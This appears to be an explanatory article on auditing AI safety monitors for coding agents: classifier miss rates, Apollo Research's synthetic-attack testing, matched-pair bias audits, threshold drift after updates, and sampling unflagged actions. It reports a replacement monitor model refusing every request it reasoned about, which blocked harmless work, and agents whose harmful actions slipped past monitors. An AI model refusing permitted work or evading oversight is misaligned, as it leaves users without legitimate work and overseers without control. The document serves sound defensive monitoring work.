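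However, Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the user didn't specify as unauthorized, and its own example of a command to block involves a vague request to clean up branches. On AmPermBench's branch tasks, the classifier missed 17 of 22 harmful actions, and none of those were file edits. Anthropic's figure deserves more weight for agents that handle routine coding, and the benchmark deserves more for agents that manage shared infrastructure from brief instructions.

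Apollo Research's test of auto mode shows how to check an improvement. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on a separate set that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Among the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic does not report how the false-alarm rate changed. The classifier received more context, which should help it distinguish attacks from harmless actions, but a lower threshold could also have produced some of the gain.

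### An audit with matched pairs

The test for the folder named "exploits", which borrowed the shooter game's design, works for any feature that should not matter, such as the agent's name, the language of the conversation or the length of the log. The designer changes only that feature and keeps each action the same.

Suppose a designer submits 400 harmful and 400 harmless actions twice, changing only the agent's name. The results are invented:

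| Agent's name | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 320 | 20 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Viper | 348 | 36 | 2.47 | 0.11 |

The name "Viper" lowers the criterion, c, by 0.29 and leaves d' almost unchanged. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.17 for the difference in c and 0.34 for the difference in d'. The margin for d' is twice as large because both measures combine the same two z values, but the formula for c halves the result. The audit therefore shows that c changed, but it can't rule out a moderate change in d'. Comparing verdicts action by action usually narrows both margins, since most actions get the same verdict under either name.

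The designer should also run the "Robin" version again to see how much the verdicts vary on identical input. Rewording the prompt is another useful check. Khullar and colleagues tried several neutral phrasings in their study of self-monitoring and found only minor differences, so their main result did not depend on one particular wording.

Some features are harder to change in isolation than a name. A translation may make the user's permission more or less specific, so someone fluent in both languages should compare the versions. Padding a log with routine steps also makes the agent look more experienced or the session more ordinary, so using several kinds of padding would help show whether length itself is responsible.

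Reading the monitor's explanations cannot replace the audit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that, in every model tested, features such as fluency and formality of writing changed the model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning.

If only c differs between the versions, the designer can hide the feature from the monitor, as with the folder's name. If the monitor needs the feature, as it needs the user's language, the designer can set a separate threshold for each version so that both have the same false-alarm rate. This requires only harmless cases, which are easy to collect. If d' is also lower in one version, separate thresholds can still equalize false alarms, but the monitor will miss more harm in that version, so a person may need to review cases in that version.

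### After a change of agent, monitor or prompt

An update can shift every score without changing their order. The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order, so it can stay the same while a fixed threshold stops working. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using probes that read a language model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds.

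In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, the result expected from a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in the harmless scores. The area under the curve never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who tracked only that number would have missed these changes in the false-alarm rate.

Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold from those scores. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, the average rate was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. This method works without new labels, and it is the right repair when an update has changed only the criterion. It can't restore lost sensitivity, so the designer still has to measure the hit rate on harmful cases. The stored prompts also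 have to resemble current traffic.

The miss rate and the false-block rate both matter when the monitor's model changes. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's monitor with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the new model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 harmless actions from another test, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

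A change to the agent or its instructions can alter the base rate of harmful actions. When Yang and colleagues gave the agents the added rules from the start, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. If harmful actions were that much rarer, the best threshold would be higher. A designer also can't use such runs to measure how often the monitor misses harmful actions, and so needs to keep a stored set of harmful actions for testing.

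*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, and calculating the share of cases on which the old and new versions reach different outcomes. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so the comparison is mainly useful for finding cases to inspect. If a monitor's verdicts vary from run to run, the designer should first calculate the same share for two runs of the old version.

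Between updates, the share of actions that raise an alarm is an easy warning sign to track. If it doubles, the agent may be doing more harm, users may have started a new kind of legitimate work, or the effective threshold may have fallen. Reviewing a sample of the alarms helps distinguish these explanations.

### Looking for misses among unflagged actions

Reviewing alarms shows how many are real, but not how much harm the monitor misses. If a change makes the monitor miss twice as much, the share of its alarms that are real may stay the same. To estimate misses, reviewers have to examine a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode can't provide this estimate, because it included only sessions that the safety pipeline had flagged.

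Misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor has auto mode's hit rate of 83% and false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Among a million actions, it catches 830 harmful ones and misses 170. About 995,000 actions raise no alarm, so about 1 in 5,850 of them is a miss. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, reviewers need to examine about 3 × 5,850, or 17,500, of the actions that raised no alarm. At half a minute each, that takes 146 hours. To estimate the number of misses to within 50% either way, reviewers need to find about 16, which means examining about 94,000 actions.

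A smaller sample can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers examine 3,000 unflagged actions, they will most likely find no harmful ones. But by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged actions could still be harmful, which is about 1,000 misses. With the 830 hits, that would make the miss rate about 55%.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on actions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged actions contains 136 of the 170 misses. A random sample of 2,000 from that group would include about 27 of them, enough to estimate the group's total fairly well. The other 34 misses would be spread over 985,000 lower-scoring actions. A sample of 3,000 from those would probably contain none, but that result would also be consistent with nearly 1,000 misses among them. Concentrating on high scores is therefore a good way to find misses close to the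 threshold, but not to set an upper limit on the number of harmful actions with low scores.

An automated reviewer with more information, such as tool results and the session's outcome, can review many more actions than people can. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes how to combine many machine-made labels with a few human ones to track a model's error rate over time. In its question-answering test, more accurate labelling models gave more precise estimates.

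Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the count of misses. If reviewers wrongly label 1 harmless action in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 17,500 actions with only 3 real misses will appear to contain about 17 more. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone uses the count to move the threshold.
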